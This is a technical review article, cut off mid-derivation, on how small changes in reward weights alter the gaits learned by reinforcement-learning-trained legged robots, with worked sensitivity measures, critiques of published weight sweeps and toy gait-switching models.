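# Specification brittleness in learned robot control: how small changes in reward weights alter behaviour

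## How a weighted reward becomes a robot's motion

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers now widely use this method to make legged robots walk, run and jump. The engineer defines the score, called the reward, instead of the motion itself, and training finds a motion that scores well. The reward is usually a weighted sum of several measured quantities, such as how closely the robot follows a commanded speed, how hard its motors work, and whether it has fallen.

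Engineers mostly choose the weights in that sum by hand. Sometimes a modest change in one weight, or in a training setting that acts like one, produces a different gait, a robot that stands still, or one that falls over. Specification brittleness means that a small change in the stated objective, or in the settings that act on it, causes a large change in learned behaviour. Judging how serious it is requires knowing how a weight affects motion and what should count as "small" and "large".

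### One robot, a hundred decisions a second

*The MIT Humanoid Robot* (Chignoli, Kim and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-legged robot built for flips and spinning jumps. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated version of it to run. They locked the arms, which left ten leg joints to control.

The state is the positions and velocities of all the robot's parts at one instant. Sensors deliver only part of this, called the observation. Here the observation is 38 numbers, including joint angles and speeds, body height and velocity, the direction of gravity, which feet touch the ground, and the commanded velocity. The policy is the learned rule that turns these numbers into an action. Here the policy is a small neural network, and the action is a target angle for each of the ten joints. A simple controller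 converts each target into a motor torque of 30 newton-metres per radian of difference between the target and actual angles, plus a damping term. The simulator then advances the physics by a hundredth of a second and computes the reward for that step, and the cycle repeats.

Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

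return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 for the MIT Humanoid. At 100 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for about 5%, so rewards more than a few seconds away have little effect on the objective. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

An episode ends early when the robot fails. Jeon and colleagues define failure as a body speed of 10 m/s, a rotation rate of 5 radians per second, a tilt of roughly 45 degrees, or a collision between the robot's own parts. Simulated episodes also stop at a time limit, even though the robot is still running well. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, point out that an algorithm that treats time-outs as falls wrongly ignores all the reward that would have followed.

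### Reading a reward table

With r_i for each reward term (one measured quantity) and w_i for its weight, the reward at each step is

r = Σ w_i r_i

*Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form for four-legged robots, and so does most of the field. The table below lists the eight baseline terms that Jeon and colleagues used for the MIT Humanoid. The last two columns use an assumed but plausible moment of running to illustrate what each term contributes.

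| Reward term | Weight | Assumed moment | Contribution to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 10 | 0.5 m/s off the command | +6.07 |
| Angular velocity tracking | 5 | 0.5 rad/s off the command | +3.03 |
| Change in joint targets | −0.001 | each target moves 0.05 rad | −0.25 |
| Change in that change | −0.0001 | 0.02 rad per joint | −0.004 |
| Torque, squared | −0.0001 | 30 Nm in each of ten joints | −0.90 |
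| Torque beyond a soft limit | −0.01 | within the limit | 0 |
| Joint angle beyond a soft limit | −10 | within the limit | 0 |
| Termination | −100 | no failure | 0 |

(The joint-limit row of the published table repeats the torque formula, apparently by a slip. The accompanying text defines separate limits for the joints.)

The two tracking terms are bell-shaped functions of the error. Linear tracking is exp(−error²/0.5), so a perfect match gives the full reward of 10, an error of 1 m/s gives 1.35, and an error of 2 m/s gives almost nothing. The torque term is the sum of the squared torques over all joints, so it has no such upper bound. A term's weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The linear tracking weight is 100,000 times the torque weight, but in the assumed moment the linear tracking contribution is less than seven times the torque contribution. Raising the torque weight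 tenfold, to a still small −0.001, increases the torque penalty for the same motion to 9.0 per step, which nearly cancels the combined reward from the two tracking terms.

The same arithmetic explains why weights do not carry over between machines. Affonso and colleagues use a torque weight of −0.000025 for ANYmal, a fairly large four-legged robot, and −0.0002 for the smaller Unitree Go1 and Go2. The second weight is eight times the first, but the term squares the torque, so the penalty is the same if ANYmal's torques are 2.8 times as high. The reward for a sprinting humanoid in *Push the Limit* (2026) has weights ranging from 2.0 for forward speed to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration, and most of that gap is probably due to units.

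The termination penalty works differently because it applies only once, so the effect of its −100 weight depends on the reward the robot would have collected by staying up. A robot that collects 7.9 per step, as in the table, has a discounted future worth about 790. If it falls, it loses that 790 as well as the 100, so the explicit penalty is the smaller part of the loss. Early in training, when a clumsy policy earns perhaps 1 per step, the penalty and the lost future reward are equal. If the per-step penalties outweigh the tracking rewards, so that each step brings −2, staying up yields −200 and falling yields −100, and the robot does better by falling.

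Multiplying a weight by the typical size of its term is the right first step, but it is not enough, because a weight affects the choice between two motions only to the extent that its term differs between them. If running upright and running with a lean use exactly the same torque, changing the torque weight will not affect which one earns the higher reward.

No row of the table describes a gait. Affonso and colleagues make the same point about their own reward, where the stepping pattern emerges from speed tracking and the various penalties. The weights affect the gait only indirectly, so the effect of changing one is hard to predict from the table.

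A printed weight may not be the value used throughout training. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), the software multiplies every weight by the length of the time step, and the weights of the regularisation terms start at zero and rise to their printed values over the first 10,000 training steps. A printed weight is also the result of a search. Jeon and colleagues adjusted the baseline weights until the robot ran reasonably well and then froze them, so the table omits the settings that did not work.

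### How training turns the reward into a policy

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Jeon and colleagues used, works in rounds. The current policy drives thousands of simulated copies of the robot for a short stretch, with some randomness in its actions so that the copies try variations. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state. If an action led to more than the critic predicted, its advantage A is positive and the algorithm makes that action more likely; if it led to less, the algorithm makes it less likely. With ρ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

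min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, the formula offers no further gain from making a good action more than 20% likelier in a single round, and this keeps the policy from lurching. PPO then throws the data away and begins the next round. The reward weights enter the formula only through A.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores past steps in a large memory, which held five million steps in Sabatini and colleagues' set-up, and learns from each step many times. Its critics estimate the return of an action in a given state, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at every step, equal to a coefficient α times the policy's entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its choices). α is in effect another weight in the reward sum, although the algorithm usually adjusts it automatically.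 Sabatini and colleagues matched PPO's performance with SAC on seven different legged robots, using PPO's reward functions unchanged. They also report that a high reward did not always come with natural movement on one of these robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid.

Both algorithms need far more experience than a physical robot can supply. Jeon and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps in each of 1,000 rounds, a total of 98 million steps, or about 273 hours of running. Training converged in around half an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. A real humanoid would need more than eleven days of continuous running and would fall often early in training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain that they train in simulation and transfer the finished policy because hardware trials on human-sized bipeds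 are expensive. They varied the simulated physics during training to prepare their robot, Cassie, which is 1.1 metres tall and weighs 31 kilograms, for the real world. Fast simulation also makes it practical to change one reward weight, retrain, and observe how the behaviour changes.

### Measuring brittleness

Total reward is not a valid way to compare two runs with different weights, because changing the weights also changes how motion is scored. A motion with the torques in the table scores 0.9 lower per step with a torque weight of −0.0002 than with −0.0001, even though the robot moves identically. Doubling every weight doubles the total reward but leaves the best policy unchanged.

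Jeon and colleagues avoided this problem when they added extra terms, such as one for an upright posture, to the baseline reward. They compared the resulting policies on the baseline reward alone, whose weights they had fixed. This is sound as long as the weight under study is outside the baseline. If it is inside, the researcher can score all the policies afterwards with one common set of weights. Even under a common reward, policies with similar scores can move differently. In Jeon and colleagues' study, the policies trained with and without the extra terms performed similarly, but those trained on the baseline alone tended to make the robot run with its legs turned inward.

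So the comparison needs behaviour metrics: physical measures of the motion that do not depend on the reward weights. Forward speed at a given command, foot height in mid-step, energy per metre travelled and falls per hour all qualify, provided every policy faces the same commands, ground and pushes. With M for such a metric and w for a weight, a workable measure of brittleness is

B = (ΔM / M) / (Δw / w)

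that is, the relative change in behaviour divided by the relative change in the weight. Economists call a ratio of this kind an elasticity. If a 10% rise in the torque weight lowers the running speed by 10%, B is −1 and the behaviour moves in proportion. For large changes the logarithmic version, ln(M₂/M₁) / ln(w₂/w₁), behaves better. It also guards against being impressed too easily. A robot that runs at half the speed after a tenfold increase in a weight has a B of only −0.3, whereas the same slowdown after a 5% increase gives −14. Neither version works when the metric or the weight starts at zero, as when falls go from none to some, and then the plain counts have to do.

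There is no standard measure of this kind for reward weights. The closest measures are for hyperparameters, which are settings of the training algorithm that are not part of the reward, such as the learning rate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls an algorithm highly sensitive if its performance varies greatly within a narrow range of a setting, which is similar to B. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines sensitivity through performance across a whole set of simulated tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses the rank correlation between a setting and performance, which shows whether the two rise and fall together but not by how much. All three can use performance because the reward stays fixed while the setting varies, whereas changing a reward weight changes the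 reward itself.

Dividing the change in behaviour by the size of the reward change matters because large differences in behaviour often accompany large differences in the reward. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains five humanoid gaits from one reward formulation, with a speed-tracking weight of 5 for walking, 20 for running and 0 for jumping. These differences in weight are large, and the reference motions and several other terms also changed, so the result is not evidence of brittleness. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) credits shared weights for the similar gaits of all its policies, but it did not vary those weights, so it can't show whether the gaits would remain stable if they changed.

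A high B can still arise in three different ways. Suppose the torque weight goes up by 10% and the running speed drops from 3.0 to 0.3 m/s, so B is −9.

The behaviour may have jumped from one kind of motion to another at some point within that 10% change. A 1% change across that point would then produce the same collapse, making B −90, and the magnitude of B would keep growing as the step shrinks.

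The behaviour may instead change steeply but continuously with the weight. A 1% change in the weight then lowers the speed by about 9%, B stays near −9, and an engineer can tune the weight in finer steps.

The third possibility is that the weight did not cause the change. Each training run depends on a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and two runs with identical weights can end in different gaits. If speeds at the old weight already range from 0.3 to 3.0 m/s across runs, a B computed from one run at each weight is noise. A researcher can tell these cases apart with a weight sweep, which means retraining the robot at many values of one weight, with several seeds at each value and everything else fixed. Seven values with ten seeds each make 70 runs, or about 35 hours at half an hour per run. The researcher should record the speed from every run as well as the average, because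 if half the robots at some weight run and half stand still, the average is a slow jogging speed at which none of them moved.

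## What weight sweeps on robots have found

Published sweeps for legged robots are smaller than seven weight values with ten seeds each. Some compare only two or three values, others use one run per value, and several report the reward without a behaviour metric. Together they cover weight changes from 14% to a hundredfold, with much better evidence for the large changes than for the small ones.

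### Changes of fivefold and more

Jeon and colleagues used the simulated MIT Humanoid to vary the weights of three terms that designers often add to a humanoid's reward. The terms reward an upright body, a body height of 0.6 m, and legs that mirror each other and do not twist inward or outward. They first tuned the weights by hand until the robot ran acceptably, arriving at 5, 2 and 1 respectively. They then added one term at a time to the baseline reward and trained at weights from a tenth of the tuned value to ten times it. They tested each term as direct shaping, which rewards the robot at every step for being in the favoured state, and as potential-based shaping, which rewards it only for a change in that state.

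With direct shaping, a higher weight led to policies that collected the extra reward but earned less of the baseline reward. The upright term reduced the baseline reward most. A runner's torso leans into turns and rocks with each stride, so a robot cannot run well while holding its body rigidly upright. This conflict grows with the weight. The upright term is a bell-shaped function with a maximum of 1 before weighting. If it has the same width as the tracking terms, a 20-degree lean reduces the reward by about 1 per step at the tuned weight of 5 and by about 10 at a weight of 50, compared with the 15 earned for perfect tracking of both speed and turning.

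At ten times its tuned weight, the leg term can add up to 40 to the reward per step, nearly as much as the upright term's 50, yet it did less harm. This is probably because three of its four parts reward things a good runner can do anyway, such as keeping the legs from twisting. Raising the weight on those parts adds about the same amount to the reward for every good running motion, so it does little to change which motion scores highest.

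The potential-based versions were far less sensitive across the whole range. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because their tuned weights were all 1, so the upright weight went up to 10 in their sweep and to 50 in the direct one. Potential-based rewards also add up to little over a long run, because they reward changes, and gains and losses cancel.

Jeon and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind each point of the sweep, so it is unclear how much of the variation could be chance. They did, however, train ten robots with each kind of reward at the tuned weights. The variance of the final baseline reward was 0.946 with potential-based shaping, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with the baseline reward alone. For direct shaping, that is a standard deviation of 1.38. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two direct-shaping runs with identical weights would differ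 by more than 3.8 about one time in twenty. If the sweep used one run per weight, any smaller gap between two points could be chance.

Jeon and colleagues also count the lower variance as an advantage of potential-based shaping, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With ten runs in each group, chance alone often makes one variance twice the other, and the usual 5% test requires a ratio of about four.

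In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they trained the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground in the Isaac Lab simulator. One version of their reward penalised the robot for exceeding limits on quantities such as joint torque, joint speed and body tilt, with a single weight scaling all the penalties. They tried weights of 0.1, 10 and 50, with three seeds each. Only 10 produced a stable trot, the gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together. Raising that weight fivefold or cutting it a hundredfold prevented a stable trot, but the three values are too widely spaced to show where between them the trot disappears.

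*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) reports the most complete collapse. It describes more than 70 training runs on a quadruped called DHAV1, also in Isaac Lab. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude working through a coding tool, edited the weights, launched the runs and analysed the results, while a person set the broad aims. In one batch, the agent set the penalties on body height and body tilt to −10 each and the penalty on contact forces to −0.1. Every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground, and the mean reward was −0.85. In a run with milder penalties, the robot reached a reward of 65.6 and made good progress over the terrain.

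Khandelwal and Gupta attribute the collapse to aggressive penalties in general, but their best later runs used the same −10 for both height and tilt, so those two weights cannot have been enough to cause it. The contact-force penalty is a more likely cause, because the later runs set its weight to −0.01 or −0.02. In the best run, the contact-force penalty came to about 0.4, while the two tracking terms added about 8.7. If that run used −0.01, the same motion at −0.1 would incur a penalty of about 4. An untrained robot that stumbles hits the ground harder and receives much less tracking reward, so it could score better by falling quickly than by carrying on. The agent had also raised the tracking weights by then, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered.

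### Energy penalties and the choice of gait

A penalty on energy use is the best-studied reward term that affects gait. The paper usually cited is Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They trained a Unitree A1, a quadruped of about 12 kg, in the RaiSim simulator. Their reward combined speed tracking, a penalty on mechanical power with a weight of 0.04, and a bonus for staying up. Robots trained for 0.375 m/s learned to walk, those trained for 0.9 m/s to trot, and those trained for 1.5 m/s to bounce. The same three gaits appeared on the real robot.

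The energy weight stayed at 0.04 while the target speed and a survival bonus tied to it changed, so these results are not evidence that the weight determines the gait. Fu and colleagues compared only two weights, 0.04 and zero. Without the penalty, every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds.

Their figures also show that a small penalty can be effective. The trotting robot used 41.2 joules per metre at 0.97 m/s, or about 40 watts, which gives a penalty of 1.6 per step at a weight of 0.04. A robot that stood still would lose 18 per step for missing its target speed. The penalty is therefore far too weak to make standing still worthwhile, but it favours an efficient gait over a wasteful one at the same speed. On these numbers, the weight would have to rise roughly tenfold before standing still scored as well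 as that trot. The margin may be smaller during training, since even at 0.04 the robot first learned to stand still, at around round 500 of 15,000, and only then began to move.

The gait depends on the training terrain as well as the reward weight. Fu and colleagues normally trained on slightly uneven ground. When they kept the same reward but trained on flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits.

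Kordos and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, with 12 seeds for each version. They measured the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance covered. The Go2 trotted with a cost of transport of 0.28 (95% confidence interval ±0.01) when there was a power penalty, and bounded with one of 1.18 (±0.06) when there was not. These intervals are too narrow for differences between seeds to explain the fourfold gap. However, the robots reached a lower average terrain level with the penalty, 3.11 compared with 3.72 without it.

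This comparison switches a term on and off, which is about as large as a change in a reward can be.

In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) varied the weight in smaller steps, training a Unitree Go1 with energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their energy term depends on the energy used per distance travelled. Both this term and their speed-tracking term always lie between 0 and 1.

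At a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet leaving and touching the ground almost together. At 0.5, it still used much more energy than at 1.0. At 1.0, it walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 m/s, and from about 1.7 m/s trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. At 1.5, it stopped moving whenever it was commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s.

Increasing one weight by 50% turned a fast trot into standing still at the top of the speed range. The speed fell by 100%, so the brittleness measure B is −2. Its magnitude would be larger if the change happened within a narrow part of the interval between 1.0 and 1.5. At a weight of 1.5, the energy term can add more reward per step than perfect speed tracking, which adds at most 1. This may be why the robot stood still.

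Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe the weight as "not that sensitive", because a value of 1.0 worked in all their experiments, which covered straight walking, turning, rough slopes, and a simulation of the larger ANYmal-C with no retuning. A weight of 1.0 does carry over well to other tasks and to another robot, but raising it by 50%, to 1.5, leads to failures at high speed. Liang and colleagues do not report the number of runs behind this comparison. If they trained only one policy at 1.5, the failures above 1.9 m/s all come from that policy and count as one observation.

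The range of energy weights that work depends on the form of the energy term. Liang and colleagues also tried the kind of penalty that Fu and colleagues used, which has no upper limit, in a policy meant for all speeds. They found training unstable and report that a given weight usually worked only for a narrow range of speeds. Fu and colleagues' measurements may explain this. At a weight of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.4 per step for their walking robot and 5.2 for the bouncing one, so it is about twelve times as large at the higher speed. Fu and colleagues had trained a separate policy for each speed. When they trained one policy directly on all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot.

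### Fine tuning around a reward that works

An engineer with a working robot usually makes smaller changes than these. The later runs that Khandelwal and Gupta describe are closest to this practice, because the agent mostly varied one weight at a time around a good configuration. They score each run by its velocity error, which is the gap between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity and is calculated without the reward weights. The best configuration had an error of 0.263.

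Raising the two tracking weights by 14%, from 7.0 and 3.5 to 8.0 and 4.0, increased the error by 7% to 0.282, so B is about 0.5. The robot followed its commands slightly worse even though it was rewarded more for following them. The total reward still rose, from 153.4 to 174.1.

Other weights had even less effect. One penalty discourages uneven air time, where some feet stay off the ground longer than others. Changing its weight from −4 to −6 lowered the error by about 1%, from 0.266 to 0.263, though Khandelwal and Gupta call −6 a sharp optimum. Neither −5 nor −7 did better than −6.

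They also report a clear U-shaped curve for the gait weight, which rewards diagonal legs for moving together. The agent tried seven values from 0 to 2.5, and they report 0.5 as the best. However, the error was 0.271 at 0.5 and 0.27 at 1.0, which are indistinguishable at this precision. In the final configuration, halving the weight from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the error from 0.263 to 0.272, or about 3%.

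Nearly all these figures come from single runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. Khandelwal and Gupta report getting the best result five times on different graphics processors. They name three of those runs, and all three have the same error to three decimal places. Independent seeds would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the repeats probably shared a seed. If so, they show that the software is repeatable but not how much results vary between seeds. Khandelwal and Gupta also report an error of about 0.32 for runs with the stronger tracking weights, although the main run they list with those weights reached 0.27. That gap is larger than any of the improvements from fine tuning.

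Khandelwal and Gupta report that stronger penalties on height and tilt improved tracking up to a weight of −10 but became destructive at −12. If this result holds up, it is a striking case of brittleness, because a 20% increase separates one of the best gaits from a failure.

The simulator's physics engine, PhysX, kept freezing during training, and for part of the study only 30–50% of runs finished. In the plots of error against each weight, a red cross marks a run that froze before completion. If the failure at −12 is one of these, it may have nothing to do with how the robot learned to move. Freezes were so common that a single one is almost no evidence about the weight. Repeating the run with a few other seeds would have shown whether the weight caused the failure.

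### The same weights on other bodies and skills

In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) tested whether they could avoid retuning the reward for every new robot, which would be necessary if good weights always occupied a tiny range. They used one set of reward functions and one set of hyperparameters for nine simulated robots with two, three, four or six legs, including two bipeds on passive skates. The walking reward has three parts: the forward speed of the body, 0.5 times the forward speed of the feet, and 0.1 times a score for staying upright.

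With three seeds per task, the six-legged robot reached 0.59 m/s, the two four-legged ones 0.62 and 0.70 m/s, and the bipeds without skates between 1.20 and 1.45 m/s. The bipeds on skates learned to skate. Only the three-legged robot failed, reaching 0.01 m/s. Its body is very hard to walk with under any controller. In a single real-world experiment, Hafner and colleagues also trained one of the four-legged robots from scratch, and it learned to walk at about 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes of motion.

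Hafner and colleagues varied the robots' bodies but not the reward weights, so their results are indirect evidence of how well learning tolerates changes in those weights. The fastest biped earned about two and a half times as much reward for body speed as the six-legged robot, while the upright score could add no more than 0.1 for either. The balance between the two terms therefore differed by more than a factor of two, and both robots still walked.

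The reward was also easier to transfer than most because it had no torque or energy term, and the size of those terms depends most on a robot's mass and motors. Hafner and colleagues instead kept the motion within bounds by limiting the joint angles in software and averaging each motor command over the last five steps.

Rewards with penalties on motor effort seem to need more adjustment. *Learning to Walk With Less* used torque weights that differed eightfold between two sizes of robot. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one controller to track a commanded velocity on several quadrupeds, but its reward formulas and penalty weights differ between robots to suit their hardware.

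Li and colleagues trained the same robot, the biped Cassie, to walk, run and jump. They started from one nominal set of 12 reward weights and gave each skill one set for the first stage of training and another for the later stages, for a total of 72 weights. Only 24 of these differ from the nominal values, which they present as a sign that tuning was fairly simple.

Of the 24 changes Li and colleagues made, 18 are 40% or more and the other six are 25% or less. For walking, the weight on matching the reference foot height drops from 10 to 3. For the first stage of jumping, the weight on matching the commanded velocity drops from 15 to 0. For the later stages of jumping, the weight on smooth changes of action rises from 3 to 10. Li and colleagues did not test what would happen without these changes, so the table shows which weights worked but not how much each could have changed and still worked.

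Several features of their reward also make the robot's behaviour less dependent on the weights. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so no single penalty can grow without limit, and the software divides all the weights by their sum. The robot imitates a reference motion for each skill, and an episode ends early if the robot's feet stray too far from the reference height. Without early ending, the robot tended to stay on the ground early in training when it should have been running or jumping. The reference motion and early ending have much of the influence over the gait that the weights have in other rewards.

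### Small and large changes compared

The table sorts the main results by the size of the change. All the robots have legs, so the results do not directly apply to robot arms or drones.

| Size of change | Weight | Study | Runs at the new value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Speed and turn tracking, up 14% | Khandelwal and Gupta | 1 | Velocity error up 7% |
| Under 25% | Uneven air time, −6 to −5 or −7 | Khandelwal and Gupta | Apparently 1 each | No improvement |
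| Under 25% | Height and tilt, −10 to −12 | Khandelwal and Gupta | Apparently 1 | Failure, possibly a frozen simulation |
| 50% | Energy, 1.0 to 1.5 | Liang and colleagues | Not given | Robot stands still at commands above 1.9 m/s |
| Twofold | Gait, 0.5 to 0.25 | Khandelwal and Gupta | 1 | Velocity error up 3% |
| Fivefold | Limit penalties, 10 to 50 | Kordos and colleagues | 3 | No stable trot |
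| Tenfold | Upright body, 5 to 50 | Jeon and colleagues | Not given | Much lower baseline reward |
| Hundredfold | Limit penalties, 10 to 0.1 | Kordos and colleagues | 3 | No stable trot |
| Term removed | Energy | Kordos and colleagues | 12 | Trot becomes bounding, energy cost up fourfold |

The claim that an energy penalty changes a quadruped's gait is well supported. One study supports it with 12 seeds, and two other groups saw wasteful gaits on different robots when they left the penalty out. It is also fairly safe to say that a tenfold error in the weight of a term that conflicts with the task can ruin the motion. Neither result shows brittleness in the strict sense, because the changes in the reward were large.

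None of these studies reliably shows a weight change below 25% making a robot switch gait, stand still or fall. The clearest effect is the 7% rise in velocity error, which is proportionally smaller than the weight change that preceded it and comes from one run. These results are only weak evidence that small changes are safe. They come from one robot and a handful of runs, all near settings the agent had already selected because they worked.

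Liang and colleagues' result most deserves a proper test. Their robot stopped moving at high commanded speeds after a 50% increase in the energy weight. Training ten seeds at each of six weights between 1.0 and 1.5 would take 60 runs. If the speed fell gradually across that range, an engineer could find a safe weight by reducing it slightly. If most robots ran at 1.2 and most stood still at 1.3, the usual practice of adjusting a weight slightly and retraining would be much riskier.

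## Why the best behaviour can jump when a weight moves slightly

Liang and colleagues' robot trotted when the energy weight was 1.0, but stood still at high commanded speeds when the weight was 1.5. Training may have stopped short of the best policy at the higher weight, or the best policy may really be different there. To examine the second explanation separately, we can assume that training always finds the policy with the highest return and work out mathematically how that policy depends on the weights.

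### A controller that changes smoothly

Consider a cart that must return to a target. Its distance from the target is x, the controller sets its velocity u directly (x′ = u), and cost builds up at the rate

q x² + r u²

A cost is a negative reward, so q and r are weights, one on being in the wrong place and the other on effort. By a standard result in control theory, the best controller has the form u = −kx, so the cart moves faster the further it has to go. If it starts one metre away, the position part of the total cost comes to q/(2k) and the effort part to rk/2. A larger gain k lowers the first and raises the second, and the total is smallest at

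k = √(q/r)

Raising q by 10% therefore raises k by 4.9%. If q and r were equal initially, the cart halves its distance in 0.66 seconds instead of 0.69. The brittleness measure B is about 0.5 whatever the starting weights, and even a tenfold error in q changes k by a factor of only 3.2. The change in k is small because k can take any value and the total cost has a single minimum, which shifts gradually as the weights change.

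### Three gaits and two switches

A legged robot may have only a few good ways to move. Suppose it has three, with the illustrative speeds and energies below, and the reward at each step is speed minus w times energy.

| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Energy per step | Score | Score at w = 0.16 | Score at w = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 1 | 4 | 1 − 4w | 0.36 | 0.32 |
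| Running | 2 | 10 | 2 − 10w | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Running and walking score the same when 2 − 10w = 1 − 4w, which gives w = 1/6, or about 0.167. Walking and standing still score the same at w = 1/4. Running is best below 1/6, walking between 1/6 and 1/4, and standing still above 1/4.

Raising w from 0.16 to 0.17, an increase of 6%, halves the speed and cuts the energy by 60%, so B for speed is −8. Raising w from 0.166 to 0.167 also halves the speed, and B is then about −83. Raising w from 0.17 to 0.24, an increase of 41%, changes nothing. Someone who swept the weight only within that range might conclude that the energy weight hardly matters.

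The best behaviour jumps because the robot has only three gaits, with gaps between their speeds. If it could move at any speed v for an energy of v² + 3v, which fits all three gaits in the table, the best speed would be (1/w − 3)/2. Moving w from 0.16 to 0.17 would then lower the best speed from 1.63 to 1.44 m/s, or by 11%.

Filling the gaps does not always make the response gradual. If the energy were 0.1v² + 3v, each extra bit of speed would take almost as much energy as the last, and the best speed would fall smoothly from 2 m/s to zero as w rose by only 13%, from 0.294 to 0.333. An engineer adjusting weights in steps of 15% could not tell this change from a jump.

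Real robots probably show both patterns. Within a trot, a robot can lengthen or shorten its stride by small amounts, so its speed can change gradually. Switching from a trot to a bound changes the order in which the feet land, and the gaits in between may be inefficient or unstable.

### A trot that no weight makes best

The robot could also have a fourth gait, a trot at 1.4 m/s with an energy of 7. The trot is faster than walking and uses less energy than running, so no other gait is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The behaviours with this property form the Pareto front, which includes all four gaits.

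The trot scores 1.4 − 7w. It beats running only if w is above 0.2 and walking only if w is below 0.133, so no weight makes it the best of the four, and an engineer who tried every weight would never see this robot trot.

A graph of speed against energy shows why. A straight line from walking to running passes through 1.5 m/s at an energy of 7, and the trot lies just below that line. A weighted sum can only pick out points on the outer edge of the set, which researchers in this field call the convex hull. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines it as the set of policies that maximise the weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. If the trot reached 1.6 m/s for the same energy, it would lie above the line and would be best for every w from 0.133 to 0.2. The single drop from 2 m/s to 1 m/s would then become two smaller ones.

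*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example from mining. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two kinds of client, but it may never have the highest weighted sum of yields, whatever the prices.

Other scoring rules can select the trot. Chebyshev scoring sets an ideal point, here the speed of running at the energy of standing, and scores each gait by the larger of its two weighted shortfalls from that point. With a weight of 1 on speed and 0.1 on energy, the trot wins with the smallest score, 0.7, compared with 2 for standing and 1 for both walking and running. Walking wins once the energy weight passes 0.143, so the best gait can jump under this rule too. Replacing the energy weight with a limit, such as choosing the fastest gait with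 an energy of at most 7, would also select the trot.

In practice, Chebyshev scoring has not clearly improved on weighted sums. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the two in simple simulated environments. Chebyshev scoring found solutions that weighted sums missed, but each method did better in one of the two experiments.

Scoring a total by its distance from an ideal fits poorly with the usual training algorithms, which add up rewards step by step. In the 2014 survey's two-step example, the ideal total is 3 on each of two objectives. The first step gives rewards of 0 and 3, and the second gives 3 and 0, so the total matches the ideal and scores 0. Scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03.

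A robot that runs in a random half of its episodes and walks in the rest averages 1.5 m/s at an energy of 7, which beats the trot. If such mixtures count as policies, the trot is no longer on the Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives the general rule that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, but may miss some when policies must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact to defend weighted sums.

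The half-and-half mixture of running and walking has limited use for an engineer. It is best only when w is exactly 1/6, where pure running and pure walking score equally well, so the reward gives no reason to prefer it to either. It also doesn't produce a steady 1.4 m/s, because the robot runs on some days and walks on others.

### Kinks in the best return

Each gait's score is a straight line when plotted against w. The best score at each weight follows the highest of these lines:

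- 2 − 10w up to w = 1/6
- 1 − 4w from there to w = 1/4
- 0 beyond that

The survey makes the same point for any number of policies. The best return is a convex function of the weights, made of straight pieces, and the best behaviour jumps where the pieces meet.

As w rises past 1/6, the best gait switches from running to walking, but the best score changes continuously because both gaits score 1/3 at that point. The slope of the best score against w is minus the energy of the best gait, so it goes from −10 to −4. An engineer who logged only the total reward could easily miss the point where the speed halves.

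Convexity also means that raising the weight on a penalty can never increase the penalised quantity, provided training is perfect. Suppose policy 1, with energy E₁, is best at w₁, and policy 2, with energy E₂, is best at a higher weight w₂. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight. Adding the two inequalities gives

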